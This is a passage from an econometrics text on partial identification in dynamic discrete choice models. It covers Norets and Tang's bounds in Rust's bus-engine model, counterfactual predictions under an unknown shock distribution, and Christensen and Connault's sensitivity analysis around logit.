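A distribution with two clusters also produces the ends of this set. If 90% of the shock differences lie near −1.39 and 10% near 12.48, any cut-off between the clusters gives an exit rate of 10%. If the cut-off is just below the upper cluster, staying has a lifetime advantage of almost 12.48. The chance to leave later is then worth almost nothing, because leaving is never much better than staying, and the firm must be earning about 0.62 per period. If the cut-off is just above the lower cluster, the chance to leave is worth about 1.39 next period, and the firm must be losing about 1.39 per period while it stays.

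### The bus-engine simulation

Norets and Tang tested their method on a version of Rust's bus model in which they knew the true answer. As in the version with linear costs, replacing an engine has a payoff of zero, and keeping it has the payoff

u(0, k) = θ₀ + θ₁k

where k is the mileage interval, from 1 to 90. The intercept θ₀ mostly reflects the replacement cost that Zurcher avoids by keeping the engine. The slope θ₁ is negative because older engines cost more to run.

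Norets and Tang set θ₀ = 5.0727, θ₁ = −0.002293 and β = 0.999, and gave the shock difference a logistic distribution. Each month an engine in service stays in its mileage interval with probability 0.3919, moves up one interval with probability 0.5953, and otherwise moves up two. These values follow Rust's estimates for one group of buses, except that Norets and Tang lowered θ₀ by 5 and β by 0.0009. Without these changes, their simulated data contained no replacements at very low mileage.

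They then solved the Bellman equation for the exact replacement probabilities and computed which parameters are compatible with them when F is unknown. Because the probabilities are exact, sampling error plays no role, and the size of the set comes entirely from not knowing the shock distribution. With linear costs, the set includes parameter values five times as large as the true ones. A researcher who correctly assumed logistic shocks would recover the true values exactly.

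The set is much larger if costs are not assumed to be linear. Searching a space of 90 payoffs is impractical, so Norets and Tang used an argument about the tails of F. In the lowest mileage interval, next month's mileage has the same distribution whether Zurcher keeps the engine or replaces it. The continuation values therefore cancel, leaving −δ as the payoff of keeping the engine. The largest possible value of this payoff depends on how far out the lowest quantile can lie.

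Write p for the replacement probability at that mileage. Lemma 4 requires δ > −e/p, and the scale normalization keeps e below 2(1 − p) log 2. The payoff of keeping the engine can therefore be anything up to

2(1 − p) log 2 / p

which is about 1.39/p when p is small. If Zurcher hardly ever replaces an engine at some mileage, his choices show that keeping it is usually better, but the amount depends on rare shocks. A few extreme shocks in favour of replacement could produce the same replacement probability even if keeping the engine were worth far more.

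Norets and Tang report that the set of payoffs without linearity includes values more than 1,000 times the true ones. They attribute this to the smallest replacement probability being of the order of 10⁻⁴, which lets δ reach the order of 10⁴. These figures do not match the parameters they list. With θ₀ = 5.0727, the replacement probability in the lowest mileage interval is 1/(1 + exp(5.0704)), or about 0.006. The largest compatible payoff there is about 221, 44 times the true value of 5.07. The ratio stays below 100 at other mileages too.

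The reported figures do fit Rust's original intercept of about 10.07, before the reduction by 5. With that intercept, the smallest probability is about 0.00004 and the payoff can reach about 32,800, more than 3,000 times its true value. The claim therefore seems to describe the original intercept. With the parameters that Norets and Tang list, the payoff can still be tens of times its true value.

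Linear costs exclude the most extreme of these cases. A payoff near 221 in the lowest mileage interval requires almost all the shock differences to lie near 1.39, with about 0.6% of them near −221. The payoff of keeping an engine would then be about 85 in every other interval, but a straight line cannot fall from 221 to 85 in one step and then stay flat. Linearity therefore restricts the shock distribution as well as the payoffs, although it still leaves a fivefold range.

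Part of this uncertainty comes from the narrow range of replacement probabilities. With the listed parameters, the probability is below 20% even at the highest mileage, so all 90 cut-offs lie in the lowest fifth of the shock distribution. The other four fifths can take almost any form, as long as the whole distribution has mean zero and the chosen scale.

Norets and Tang also applied the method to Rust's own data for the same group of buses. Rust had assumed Gumbel shocks and estimated θ₀ at 10.075 (standard error 1.582) and θ₁ at −0.002293 (standard error 0.000639). His standard errors don't include uncertainty about whether the shocks are Gumbel. Norets and Tang computed a 90% confidence set that allows for sampling error but assumes no particular shape for F, and concluded from it that the distributional assumption can have an "enormous effect" on estimated payoffs.

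The method is not limited to two payoff parameters. In a supplement, Norets and Tang consider a firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. If it is, its payoff is

θ₁s / (2 + c)² − θ₂ − θ₃ × (1 if the firm was not in the market last period, 0 if it was)

where s is the size of the market, c is the number of competitors, θ₂ is a fixed cost and θ₃ is an entry cost. With five market sizes, three numbers of competitors and two possible past decisions, there are 30 observed states. They computed the identified set for all three parameters using the same linear programs.

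### Keeping the quantiles close to logistic

Some of the distributions behind these extreme payoffs are hard to believe. An economist may not know the exact shape of F and still doubt that a superintendent's monthly shocks fall into two distant clusters. Norets and Tang let researchers add this kind of judgement as a limit on how far each quantile may lie from the logistic one:

|δ − logistic quantile| < bd × max{ |logistic quantile − normal quantile|, σ }

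Here σ is the standard deviation of the logistic distribution, 1.81, and bd is a number the researcher chooses. Setting bd to infinity removes the restriction, and smaller values keep F closer to the logistic shape. The formula includes σ because the restriction would otherwise leave hardly any freedom near the median, where logistic and normal quantiles almost coincide. The limits are linear in δ, so the researcher can add them to the same linear program.

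Norets and Tang compared bd = ∞, 1 and 0.25 in the simulation and found that tightening the restriction made the set of cost parameters considerably smaller. If one gives the normal distribution the same variance as the logistic, σ is the larger term in the formula, and in the lowest mileage interval δ can differ from its true value of −5.07 by at most 1.81 when bd = 1 and 0.45 when bd = 0.25. The payoff of keeping the engine at that mileage is then within 36% of the truth when bd = 1 and within 9% when bd = 0.25, even without linear costs. However, the restriction made little difference to most of the counterfactual choice probabilities.

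The two small examples show a limitation of restricting only quantiles. For the myopic decision-maker, the table gives the identified set for the utility difference in the state where action 1 is chosen with probability 0.8. For the firm that may leave, it gives the identified set for the firm's payoff. In both examples, the limits also apply to the median.

| Restriction on F | Static utility difference | Firm's payoff from staying |
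|---|---|---|
| None (bd = ∞) | −1.39 to 5.55 | −1.39 to 0.62 |
| Median equal to zero | 0 to 3.47 | −0.66 to 0.35 |
| bd = 1 | −0.43 to 3.20 | −1.13 to 0.20 |
| bd = 0.25 | 0.93 to 1.84 | −0.58 to 0.13 |
| Logistic | 1.39 | 0.01 |

The tightest limit reduces the static set to 13% of its original width but the firm's set only to 35%, and the sign of the firm's payoff remains unknown. In a static model the utility difference is a quantile, so limiting the quantile directly limits the utility difference. The firm's payoff also depends on the truncated mean e, which the restriction limits only indirectly, because the average shock between the median and the 90% quantile must lie between those two numbers. Observing more states would narrow the gaps between quantiles and so tighten the limits on e. Without them, the researcher would need to restrict the truncated means as well, which is also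 possible in a linear program.

The choice of bd is a judgement about which shocks are plausible, not the result of a statistical test. Norets and Tang suggest trying several values to see how much the results depend on it. A conclusion about the sign of a payoff is better supported if it holds at bd = 1 than if it holds only at bd = 0.25.

### When the discount factor is also unknown

All the sets so far assume that the discount factor β is known. Norets and Tang also recomputed the bus simulation for a fine grid of discount factors and found compatible cost parameters at every value they tried. With F unrestricted, the data cannot rule out any discount factor between 0 and 1, even though the cost function is linear.

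The set of compatible combinations is still informative, because each discount factor β has its own range of cost parameters. Someone who learned β from another source could discard the ranges for all other values. Restricting the quantiles also narrows the set. With bd = 0.25, no cost parameters fit the data when β is below 0.52, so the discount factor must lie in [0.52, 1).

Economists can get narrower intervals if they assume they know F. In that case, *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* shows that assumptions such as payoffs rising with a state variable can bound β, even without a linear formula. The paper applies this to farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, between 2012 and 2023. For fields where farmers planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, assuming that payoffs rise with market profitability gives an interval of [0.681, 0.848]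 for β.

That interval lies below the 0.9 to 0.99 range that most applied studies use for the discount factor, so it would matter for policy. But it depends on the assumed shock distribution. In Norets and Tang's simulation, even assuming a linear payoff function did not limit β until they also restricted F. The two results do not contradict each other, because they concern different data and different restrictions on payoffs. Still, the bus result is a reason to recompute the Iowa interval with other shock distributions.

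### If the shocks depend on the observed state

All of these sets depend on F being the same in every state. Lemma 4 requires this because it compares the quantiles of different states as points on a single distribution. Lemma 1 would hold without it, since each state could have its own quantile and truncated mean from its own distribution.

We can work out what remains if each state may have its own F. Let w₁ be the value of being free to abandon action 1 in a given state, and w₀ the value of being free to abandon action 0. The expected value Q is v₁ + w₁ and also v₀ + w₀, so

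w₁ = Q − u₁ − βG₁Q

w₀ = Q − u₀ − βG₀Q

If each state has its own shock distribution, the conditions of Lemma 4 reduce to w₁ and w₀ being positive. Take any utilities, and let Q equal the same number c in every state. The probabilities in each row of G₁ add up to one, so βG₁Q is βc, and w₁ equals (1 − β)c − u₁. If c is large enough, both w₁ and w₀ are positive in every state. We can then choose a distribution for each state that gives the observed choice probability.

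Any list of utilities is therefore compatible with any choice probabilities if the shocks can depend on the state and be arbitrarily large. Assuming linear costs does not narrow the set, because every intercept and slope would still fit. This supports Norets and Tang's decision to keep the assumption that the shock distribution does not depend on the state, since their bounds are informative only because of it. The assumption is weaker than logit, which implies it, but it may still fail for ageing engines.

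Some conclusions in static models require only a weaker assumption. The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) considers a two-action model that restricts only one quantile of the shock, which must be the same in every state. If that quantile is the median and it equals zero, action 1 has the higher utility whenever its choice probability is above one half, even if the spread and shape of the shocks vary from state to state. In a dynamic model, the same reasoning gives only the sign of v₁ − v₀. Recovering per-period utilities from lifetime values also requires the truncated means, which a common median does not determine.

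A researcher who doubts that shocks are independent of the state could instead limit the shock distribution in each state separately. In the three-state example, if the quantiles stay within the bd = 0.25 limits, the first utility difference lies between 0.93 and 1.84, whether or not the states share a distribution. In a dynamic model, the researcher would also need to limit the truncated means in each state, which requires a judgement about how often the decision-maker faces very large shocks.

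## Predictions when the shock distribution is unknown

A bus company planning new routes needs utilities only to predict how often it will have to replace engines. Norets and Tang take the same view of applied work in general. The choice probabilities after a change are the main object of interest, and the utilities and F are means of getting them. A prediction can also be much more certain than the utilities behind it, because each compatible list of utilities comes with its own compatible shock distributions, and very different combinations may lead to nearly the same behaviour after the change.

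### One shock distribution before and after the change

Write p for the observed choice probabilities and p̃ for those after a change in payoffs or transition probabilities. Corollary 5 in Norets and Tang defines the identified set for p̃. A candidate p̃ belongs to it if we can find permitted utilities, the new utilities that the policy would turn them into, and quantiles and truncated means for both situations, such that

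- the equation of Lemma 1 holds for p with the old payoffs and transition probabilities;
- the same equation holds for p̃ with the new ones;
- all the quantiles and truncated means, old and new, satisfy the inequalities of Lemma 4 when we merge them into one list with the median.

The merged list ties the prediction to the data by requiring the same F to fit behaviour before and after the change. A new cut-off that falls between two old ones must therefore have a choice probability between theirs. The corollary assumes that the policy changes neither F nor β.

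For a given candidate, all these conditions are linear in the unknowns, so a linear program can test the candidate. In the bus model with linear costs, the program has 183 unknowns: two cost parameters, 90 truncated means before the change, 90 after it, and the median. Finding the whole set is harder than it was for payoffs because the candidate probabilities multiply the unknown new quantiles. The set therefore need not be convex, and the researcher has to test candidates one by one. A grid over 90 probabilities would be too large to search, so Norets and Tang use a random search that moves from one accepted candidate to another nearby. Every point the search finds belongs to the set, but it could miss some outlying points.

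For the myopic decision-maker in the earlier example, some predictions are exact even though the data don't determine his utilities exactly. He chooses action 1 with probability 0.8 in the first state, 0.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third. With the median of F at zero, the utility difference in the third state could be anything between −3.47 and 0. If a policy gives him the second state's payoffs whenever he is in the third, he will choose action 1 there with probability 0.5, whatever F is, because his cut-off will be the same as in the second state. If the policy closes only half the gap between the two states' payoffs, the new cut-off lies between two observed ones and the probability lies between 0.2 and 0.5. If the policy instead raises the utility difference in the first state, the new cut-off lies above all the observed ones, and the data imply only that the probability will exceed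 0.8.

A prediction about a payoff change may not involve the original utilities at all. Suppose the policy adds known amounts to payoffs and leaves the transition probabilities alone. Move every term of Lemma 1 that contains δ or e to the left-hand side and call the result H, so that only payoff terms remain on the right. Subtracting the equation before the change from the one after it gives

H̃ − H = (I − βG₁)⁻¹(ũ₁ − u₁) − (I − βG₀)⁻¹(ũ₀ − u₀)

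The right-hand side contains only the known additions to the payoffs, so the researcher can make the prediction without knowing the original payoffs. The remaining uncertainty comes from H, which depends on F.

Lemma 5 follows from this equation. If the right-hand side is not zero, p̃ cannot equal p, because equal choice probabilities would mean equal quantiles and truncated means, which would make H̃ − H zero. The identified set therefore excludes at least the prediction that nothing changes, even if the researcher places no restrictions on payoffs. (Norets and Tang print the condition with a plus sign between the two terms. Their proof needs the minus sign, since adding the same constant to every payoff changes no decision.) On its own the lemma is weak, because it rules out only one list of probabilities and does not limit how much behaviour changes.

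Work on static choice had already produced bounds of this kind. Manski (2007) studied what can be predicted about choices from sets of options that people have not yet faced, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* has a section on this problem. The linear programs of Scheid and colleagues, described earlier, also address it. In a dynamic model, the researcher must also account for how a policy changes the value of later choices.

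### Buses that age at a different rate

Norets and Tang applied Corollary 5 to their simulated bus fleet, with costs linear in mileage and the exact replacement probabilities as data. They changed only how fast mileage accumulates. The probability that an engine stays in its mileage interval for another month rises from 0.3919 to 0.6, the probability that it moves up one interval falls from 0.5953 to 0.3, and the probability that it moves up two rises from 0.0128 to 0.1. On average, an engine advances by 0.50 intervals a month instead of 0.62.

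The prediction is exact in the lowest interval because the continuation values of keeping and replacing an engine still cancel there at the new rates, so the replacement probability stays at about 0.6%.

At most other mileages, the identified set of replacement probabilities is narrow, even though the cost parameters that produce these probabilities can be five times their true values. The set abruptly becomes much wider at interval 85 and stays wide at higher mileages.

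Norets and Tang do not explain this jump. They remark, about a separate exercise with a simulated sample of 5,000 buses, that few engines reach high mileage, so replacement probabilities at high mileage are hard to estimate. This difficulty cannot explain the jump, because they computed the identified sets from exact probabilities.

A better explanation is that the predictions leave the range of the data. Solving the model approximately at their parameters, with logistic shocks, gives these replacement probabilities:

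| Mileage interval | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| 70 | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| 85 | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| 90 | 14.0% | 14.7% |

The highest probability in the data is 14.0%, at interval 90. After the change, the probability rises from just below 14.0% at interval 84 to just above it at interval 85, where the sets widen. Below interval 85, each new cut-off falls between two old ones, and the old probabilities are close together. Around interval 50, for instance, neighbouring old probabilities differ by only about 0.2 percentage points.

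The data provide almost no information about F beyond 14.0%, which we can confirm by changing F only there. We keep the logistic distribution for the lowest 14% of shock differences and rearrange the other 86% without changing their mean. Since F has mean zero, the truncated mean above any cut-off is minus the contribution from below it. The rearrangement therefore does not change any of the 90 quantiles or 90 truncated means, and the true cost parameters still reproduce every observed replacement probability.

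The predictions for high mileage do change. In the new situation the cut-off at interval 90 lies slightly above every old cut-off. The replacement probability there can range from close to 14%, if the rearranged distribution has almost no shocks in the gap, to close to 100%, if most of the shocks lie right at the bottom of the gap. Nothing in the data favours the logistic figure of 14.7% over other values in this range.

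The uncertain probabilities barely affect the number of engines the bus company has to buy, because at these parameters fewer than one engine in a thousand lasts until interval 85. A large cut in the price of engines could change this by pushing replacement probabilities above 14% at mileages that many engines reach. At low prices, an engine demand curve like Rust's can therefore depend on the shape of F.

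### A higher payoff for the firm

For the firm that may leave its market, we observe only one choice probability, an exit rate of 10%. Suppose a tax cut raises the firm's payoff from staying by 0.2 in every future period, and a regulator wants to predict the new exit rate.

With a discount factor of 0.95, the firm's payoff is

u = 0.05δ − 0.95W(δ)

where W(δ) is the value of being free to leave next period, which the earlier example wrote as e − 0.1δ. For a general cut-off, W(δ) is the expected value of max{0, ε − δ}. We raise the left-hand side by 0.2, solve for the new cut-off and read off the probability of a shock above it.

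With logistic shocks, W(δ) = log(1 + exp(−δ)). The payoff rises from 0.010 to 0.210 and the cut-off rises from 2.20 to 4.42, so the exit rate falls to 1 / (1 + exp(4.42)), or 1.2%. The same steps with the other two distributions, each with the same variance as the logistic, give the rest of the table.

| Shock difference | New cut-off | New exit rate | Average time until exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4.42 | 1.2% | 84 periods |
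| Normal | 4.74 | 0.4% | about 220 periods |
| Laplace | 4.12 | 2.0% | 50 periods |

Under all three distributions, the firm stayed for ten periods on average before the tax cut, but the predicted average stay after the cut varies by a factor of more than four. The normal distribution has the thinnest tail, so under it, shocks large enough to drive the firm out become very rare.

If F can have any shape, the regulator can predict only that the exit rate will fall from 10% to some lower positive number. The right-hand side of the payoff equation rises with the cut-off, with a slope of 0.05 plus 0.95 times the exit rate. This slope is 0.145 at the old cut-off and can fall no lower than 0.05, so the cut-off must rise by between 1.38 and 4 units. Exit stays close to 10% if there are hardly any shocks between the old and new cut-offs, but almost stops if nearly all the shocks that used to drive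 firms out lie just above the old cut-off.

Limiting the quantiles helps only if the limit is tight. When the median and both cut-offs must satisfy the limit with bd = 0.25, the new exit rate lies between about 0.1% and 6.5%. With bd = 1, the upper end returns to 10%.

The result also depends on the scale normalization, which determines how large a payoff rise of 0.2 units is relative to the shocks. Norets and Tang observe that the normalization does not affect the identified set for predictions. This is true for a change in transition probabilities or a percentage change in payoffs, but not for a rise of a fixed number of units. Under their log 2 convention, the predicted exit rates are 1.2%, 0.3% and 2.4%.

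Data from a second market would bring the predictions under the three shapes much closer together. Suppose 1.2% of firms leave that market each period, the shocks have the same distribution in both markets, and a policy moves the first market's payoff halfway to the second's. The exit rate in the first market would then fall to 4.5% with logistic shocks, 4.8% with normal shocks and 4.4% with Laplace shocks. Without any assumption about the shape of F, the regulator could conclude only that the new exit rate will be between 1.2% and 10%. Each further market with an exit rate in that range would narrow it if the regulator knew whether that market's payoff was above or below the first market's payoff under the policy. In the bus model, the 90 mileage intervals serve this purpose.

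The shape of F matters most when a policy moves decision-makers to cut-offs outside the observed range, or into a wide gap within it. The size of the policy change alone doesn't determine how uncertain the prediction is. Replacing one state's payoffs with those of another observed state can be a large change whose outcome is certain. With a single observed state, even the effect of a tiny change is uncertain, because it depends on the density of shocks at the cut-off. For example, raising the firm's payoff by 0.01 would lower the exit rate by about 0.62 percentage points with logistic shocks, 0.67 with normal shocks and 0.54 with Laplace shocks.

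### Known shocks and flexible payoffs

Predictions can form a set even when the researcher knows F exactly, because different payoffs can fit the same choices. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) call a counterfactual identified when all models consistent with the data predict the same behavioural response to it. Some counterfactuals are identified even when the data do not identify the payoffs.

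A one-time payment on leaving would change the firm's inferred payoff from staying, as shown earlier. With logistic shocks, however, the predicted exit rate after the tax cut would still be 1.2%, because the payment shifts both sides of the equation equally. The shock distribution F is the only source of uncertainty in predicting the effect of the tax cut.

Norets and Tang prove a general version for a known F in their Lemma 3. A researcher can set the payoffs of one action to any values without affecting the prediction if the policy adds known amounts to payoffs or multiplies all of them by the same known number. Their Lemma 2 shows that this is generally false when the policy changes transition probabilities. Setting the payoff of one action to zero then usually gives wrong predictions if its true payoff varies from state to state. Setting it to zero is harmless in the bus model because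 a replacement costs the same at every mileage, but it could matter for a firm whose equipment sells for more in good times than in bad.

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) offer a general method for such cases in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. In the April 2026 version, they take F and β as known, allow any number of actions, and let the researcher state beliefs about payoffs as linear equalities and inequalities, for example that entry costs are not negative. A prediction belongs to the identified set if some list of payoffs satisfies these restrictions, reproduces the observed choices and leads to the prediction after the change. They prove that the set of predicted choice probabilities is connected and that its dimension equals the rank of a matrix the researcher can compute. Equalities can lower this dimension, but inequalities can only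 shrink the set within it. For a single number, such as average welfare, the identified set is an interval, and the researcher can find its ends with one constrained minimization and one constrained maximization. An extension allows for unknown β and F.

Their numerical example has Gumbel shocks and a subsidy that pays 20% of a firm's entry cost. At the true parameters, the subsidy lowers the firm's long-run probability of being in the market by 6.4 percentage points, because cheaper re-entry makes leaving less costly. A researcher who knows variable profits, and assumes only that staying out pays nothing and that fixed costs and entry costs are not negative, can conclude that the fall is between 0 and 12.4 points. Further restrictions, chiefly that entering costs more than the firm earns in its first period, raise the lower bound to 3.4 points. They also rule out the common assumption that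 a firm gets nothing for its assets when it leaves, which is false in this example.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also reconsider Das, Roberts and Tybout's (2007) comparison of export subsidies, using data on 64 Colombian knitting mills from 1981 to 1991. The table gives the estimated gain in export revenue per peso of subsidy under three sets of restrictions, each stricter than the one before. The first two sets are the same as in the entry example. The third also requires that the value of a firm's export assets when it stops exporting be the same in all market conditions.

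| Subsidy to | Mildest restrictions | Stricter limits on costs | Constant exit value as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export revenue | 15.13 | 15.13 | 15.13 |
| Fixed costs | 11.63 to 17.12 | 11.73 to 13.34 | 11.92 to 12.61 |
| Entry costs | 6.06 to 13.19 | 7.86 to 12.87 | 8.88 to 9.36 |

Das, Roberts and Tybout ranked revenue subsidies first, fixed-cost subsidies second and entry-cost subsidies last. The estimated sets confirm the whole ranking only in the last column. In the middle column, revenue subsidies still come first, but the sets for the other two overlap. After accounting for sampling error, the 90% confidence intervals for fixed-cost subsidies (11.01 to 13.67) and entry-cost subsidies (4.96 to 13.58) overlap even in the last column.

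The revenue subsidy has a single estimate in every column because, like the tax cut, it adds a known amount to a payoff, and because F is treated as known. If F were unknown, the subsidy's effect on the number of exporters would also be a range. The width of that range would depend on how far the subsidy moves firms beyond the export probabilities in the data.

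## How far conclusions move as shocks depart from logit

Assuming logit shocks gives a single prediction, but allowing a shock distribution of any shape may give a range of predictions too wide to use. Norets and Tang's limits on the quantiles of F are an intermediate assumption, but they apply only to models with two actions.

Christensen and Connault (2023), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, offer a more general method. They start from a reference distribution such as logit, allow every distribution within a chosen distance of it, and find the smallest and largest values that the counterfactual can take. Repeating this with larger distances shows how quickly a conclusion weakens. The method handles any number of actions and can bound welfare as well as choice probabilities.

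### Measuring distance from logit

Here F means the joint distribution of all the shocks, even when there are only two actions. Let F* be the reference distribution, under which the shocks are independent Gumbel draws. For each possible list of shocks ε, let m(ε) be its density under F divided by its density under F*. If m(ε) = 1.2, F makes those shocks 20% more likely than logit does. The divergence of F from F* is the average of a penalty φ on this ratio:

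D(F, F*) = E*[ φ(m(ε)) ]

E* is the average under F*, and φ is a convex function that equals zero at m = 1 and is positive elsewhere. Choosing φ(m) = m log m − m + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and φ(m) = ½(m − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. The neighbourhood of radius r contains every F whose divergence from F* is at most r.

If the difference between two shocks is normal with the same variance as the logistic, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the logistic is about 0.010. For the Laplace distribution it is about 0.024. These distances are so small that even someone who could see the shocks directly would need about 300 draws from the normal distribution before the odds favoured it over the logistic by 20 to 1.

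The Kullback–Leibler penalty has a drawback when the reference is Gumbel. The right tail of a Gumbel distribution is thick enough that very large shocks are cheap to add. A one-in-a-million chance of a shock of 1,000 units adds only about 0.001 to the divergence, but it adds 1 to a variance that was 1.64. The researcher fixes the unit of utility through that variance, so the penalty has to control it. Christensen and Connault therefore use a hybrid, which equals the Kullback–Leibler penalty up to m = e (about 2.72) and continues as a quadratic from there:

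φ(m) = (m − e)² / (2e) + (m − e) + 1, for m above e

A purely quadratic penalty would also control the variance, but the resulting distributions can assign zero probability to some ranges of shocks.

### From all distributions to a finite problem

Let θ stand for everything in the model that is unknown apart from F. In the bus model, θ contains the cost parameters, the 90 expected values Q(x) before a policy change and the 90 values Q̃(x) after it. Let k(ε, θ) be a function whose average is the counterfactual. The upper bound solves

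maximize E_F[ k(ε, θ) ] over θ and F, with D(F, F*) ≤ r

subject to two sets of equations, one for choices and one for values:

E_F[ 1 if v(1, x) + ε(1) ≥ v(0, x) + ε(0), otherwise 0 ] = p(x)

E_F[ max over a of { v(a, x) + ε(a) } ] − Q(x) = 0

The second set is the Bellman equation, with one equation per mileage. It appears again with the payoffs, transition probabilities and values that apply after the policy change. Further equations set the mean and variance of each shock. Minimizing instead of maximizing gives the lower bound.

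Treating the values Q as unknown numbers simplifies the problem. Once θ is fixed, every lifetime value v is known, and each equation only requires a known function of the shocks to have a given average under F. Because averages are linear in F and the neighbourhood is convex, the search over F is a convex problem, although it has infinitely many unknowns.

Duality removes the infinity. Collect the functions whose averages the model fixes in a list g(ε), and their required averages in a list P. Attach a multiplier λ to each equation and a multiplier η to the limit on divergence. The researcher can then choose m(ε) separately for each value of ε, weighing its contribution to the counterfactual against its effect on the equations and on the divergence. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the best choice is proportional to

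exp{ [ k(ε) − λ·g(ε) ] / η }

Substituting this back into the problem leaves

minimize η log E*[ exp{ (k − λ·g) / η } ] + ηr + λ·P, over λ and η > 0

This problem has one unknown per equation plus one for the divergence, and its size does not grow with r. Other penalties need one more unknown to make the probabilities add up to one. Every average is taken under F*, so the researcher can draw one large sample of Gumbel shocks and use it throughout.

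Some counterfactuals depend only on θ. One example is the average gain from a policy, which is a weighted sum of Q̃(x) − Q(x). For each θ, the dual gives the smallest divergence at which some F satisfies all the equations. The bounds on the average gain are its smallest and largest values among the θ for which this divergence is at most r.

The remaining search over θ is usually not convex. Christensen and Connault run it from several starting points to reduce the risk of stopping at a local optimum. If the search still missed the true optimum, the reported range would be too narrow.

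They also speed up the calculation by moving the Bellman equations out of the search over F and into the search over θ. For each θ, the computer finds the extreme distribution using only the choice probabilities and normalizations, then checks the Bellman equations under that distribution. They prove that this gives the same bounds. In a test on Norets and Tang's version of the bus model with r = 1, this change cut the time for one search over F from 33 seconds to a quarter of a second.

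### As the radius grows

Some distributions have an infinite divergence from logit because their tails are much fatter than the Gumbel's, so no neighbourhood contains them. Christensen and Connault prove that the bounds still approach the sharp nonparametric bounds as r grows. This result mainly requires the reference distribution to have positive density everywhere, as the Gumbel does. The counterfactual function must also be bounded in the shocks, though researchers can rewrite many unbounded cases to meet this condition.

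Christensen and Connault (2023) prove this in the *Supplement to "Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness"* by capping the density ratio m(ε). They take any F that satisfies the model, replace m(ε) with n wherever it exceeds n, and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The capped distribution has a finite divergence, and its averages approach those of F as n grows. Capping leaves small errors in the model's equations, but a further technical condition ensures that they do not affect the limit.

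The supplement also drops the assumption that the shocks are independent of the observed state. Each state gets its own distribution, which must lie within a chosen radius of the reference. With no limit on those distributions, any utilities would be compatible with any choices, as shown earlier. Limiting the radius in each state allows some dependence without losing all information.

### A subsidy for engine maintenance

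Christensen and Connault apply the method to Rust's bus model in the published article and in earlier versions. The figures here are from the May 2021 version (Christensen and Connault 2021), where they ask how much Zurcher would gain on average if maintenance costs fell by 10% at every mileage. They use the 1975 buses, costs that rise linearly with mileage, and β = 0.9999. Each shock has mean zero and the Gumbel variance.

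The observed replacement rates are noisy, and at many mileages nobody replaced an engine. Christensen and Connault therefore fit the logit model first and use its predicted replacement probabilities in place of the observed rates. They drop 19 mileages where the prediction is below 0.1%, which leaves 71 choice probabilities, 180 Bellman equations and 4 normalizations. Logit shocks reproduce these probabilities exactly, so the exercise measures sensitivity around Rust's estimates and does not test whether another shock distribution fits his records better.

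Under logit, the gain is about 73 units of utility. At a radius of r = 0.01, it can be anything from 44.6 to 105.4. At r = 1, the lower bound is close to zero and the upper bound is 160.5. Larger radii change the range little.

This range is wide almost entirely because the bounds on the maintenance cost parameter, MC, are wide. Monthly maintenance at mileage interval s costs 0.001 × MC × s. If Zurcher kept his old replacement policy, the subsidy would save him a tenth of that in every month he keeps the engine. Dividing the average monthly saving by 1 − β, which is 0.0001, gives a total gain of MC times the average mileage interval, which is known from the data (months with a replacement count as zero). Adjusting his policy to the subsidy adds only a little. The reported gains match this calculation, since each is 31.8 or 31.9 times the corresponding MC.

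The table lists the cost parameters at which Christensen and Connault's bounds occur. Gains marked "about" come from multiplying MC by 31.8. The last column shows each gain divided by the replacement cost in the same row.

| Case | Replacement cost | MC | Gain in utility | Gain in replacement costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, r = 1 | 3.19 | 0.09 | about 3 | 0.9 |
| Lower bound, r = 0.1 | 4.43 | 0.38 | about 12 | 2.7 |
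| Lower bound, r = 0.01 | 7.34 | 1.40 | 44.6 | 6.1 |
| Logit | 10.21 | 2.29 | about 73 | 7.1 |
| Upper bound, r = 0.01 | 13.40 | 3.31 | 105.4 | 7.9 |
| Upper bound, r = 0.1 | 16.13 | 4.37 | about 139 | 8.6 |
| Upper bound, r = 1 | 17.17 | 5.04 | 160.5 | 9.3 |

Multiplying the last column by the known price of a replacement gives the gain in dollars. At r = 0.01, the gain in utility ranges from 39% below the logit value to 44% above it. Measured in replacement costs, the gains at the same two solutions are only 15% below and 10% above the logit value. Much of the movement in utility is therefore a change of unit, because MC and the replacement cost rise and fall together. The last column does not give bounds on the dollar gain, because another distribution in the same neighbourhood might give a more extreme ratio. To find bounds, the researcher would have to make the ratio itself the counterfactual.

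The low end reflects a real change, not just a change of units. At r = 1, the gain falls to less than one replacement cost. A low MC can still reproduce the rise in replacements with mileage if many shock differences lie in the narrow range that contains Zurcher's cut-offs. A small change in lifetime value then changes many decisions.

Sampling error is also large in this application. Rust's standard error for the maintenance slope was 28% of the estimate. Under logit shocks, that alone gives a 95% range for the gain of roughly 33 to 113, slightly wider than the bounds at r = 0.01. The confidence sets in the 2021 version match those bounds up to rounding, which is hard to reconcile with this standard error. The published supplement describes a rescaling step in the bootstrap for this application, so the published confidence sets are preferable.

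The shock distribution enters a counterfactual twice, first when the researcher estimates the parameters and again when she solves the model after the policy change. Christensen and Connault separate the two effects in a second application, a model of marriage by Chiappori, Salanié and Weiss. Chiappori, Salanié and Weiss had found that the marriage-market gain from finishing college, rather than only attending, went from negative to positive for white American women born between 1941 and 1968. In the 2021 version, without further restrictions, the sign of this gain is uncertain for every birth year at r = 0.01. When Christensen and Connault hold the estimated preferences fixed and allow any shock distribution, the range is only about as wide as it was at r = 0.01 with both preferences and the distribution free to vary, so most of the sensitivity comes from estimation.

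### Interpreting a radius

A radius has no natural unit, and 0.01 may be larger than it sounds, so it helps to compare it with the distances between familiar distributions. A normal shock difference lies about 0.010 from the logistic, which puts it at the edge of the smallest neighbourhood in the bus application. (The divergence between joint distributions is at least as large as the divergence between the differences they imply.) An economist who would accept normal shocks as readily as logit ones therefore has little reason to use a radius below 0.01. One who would also accept Laplace shocks needs a radius of at least 0.024.

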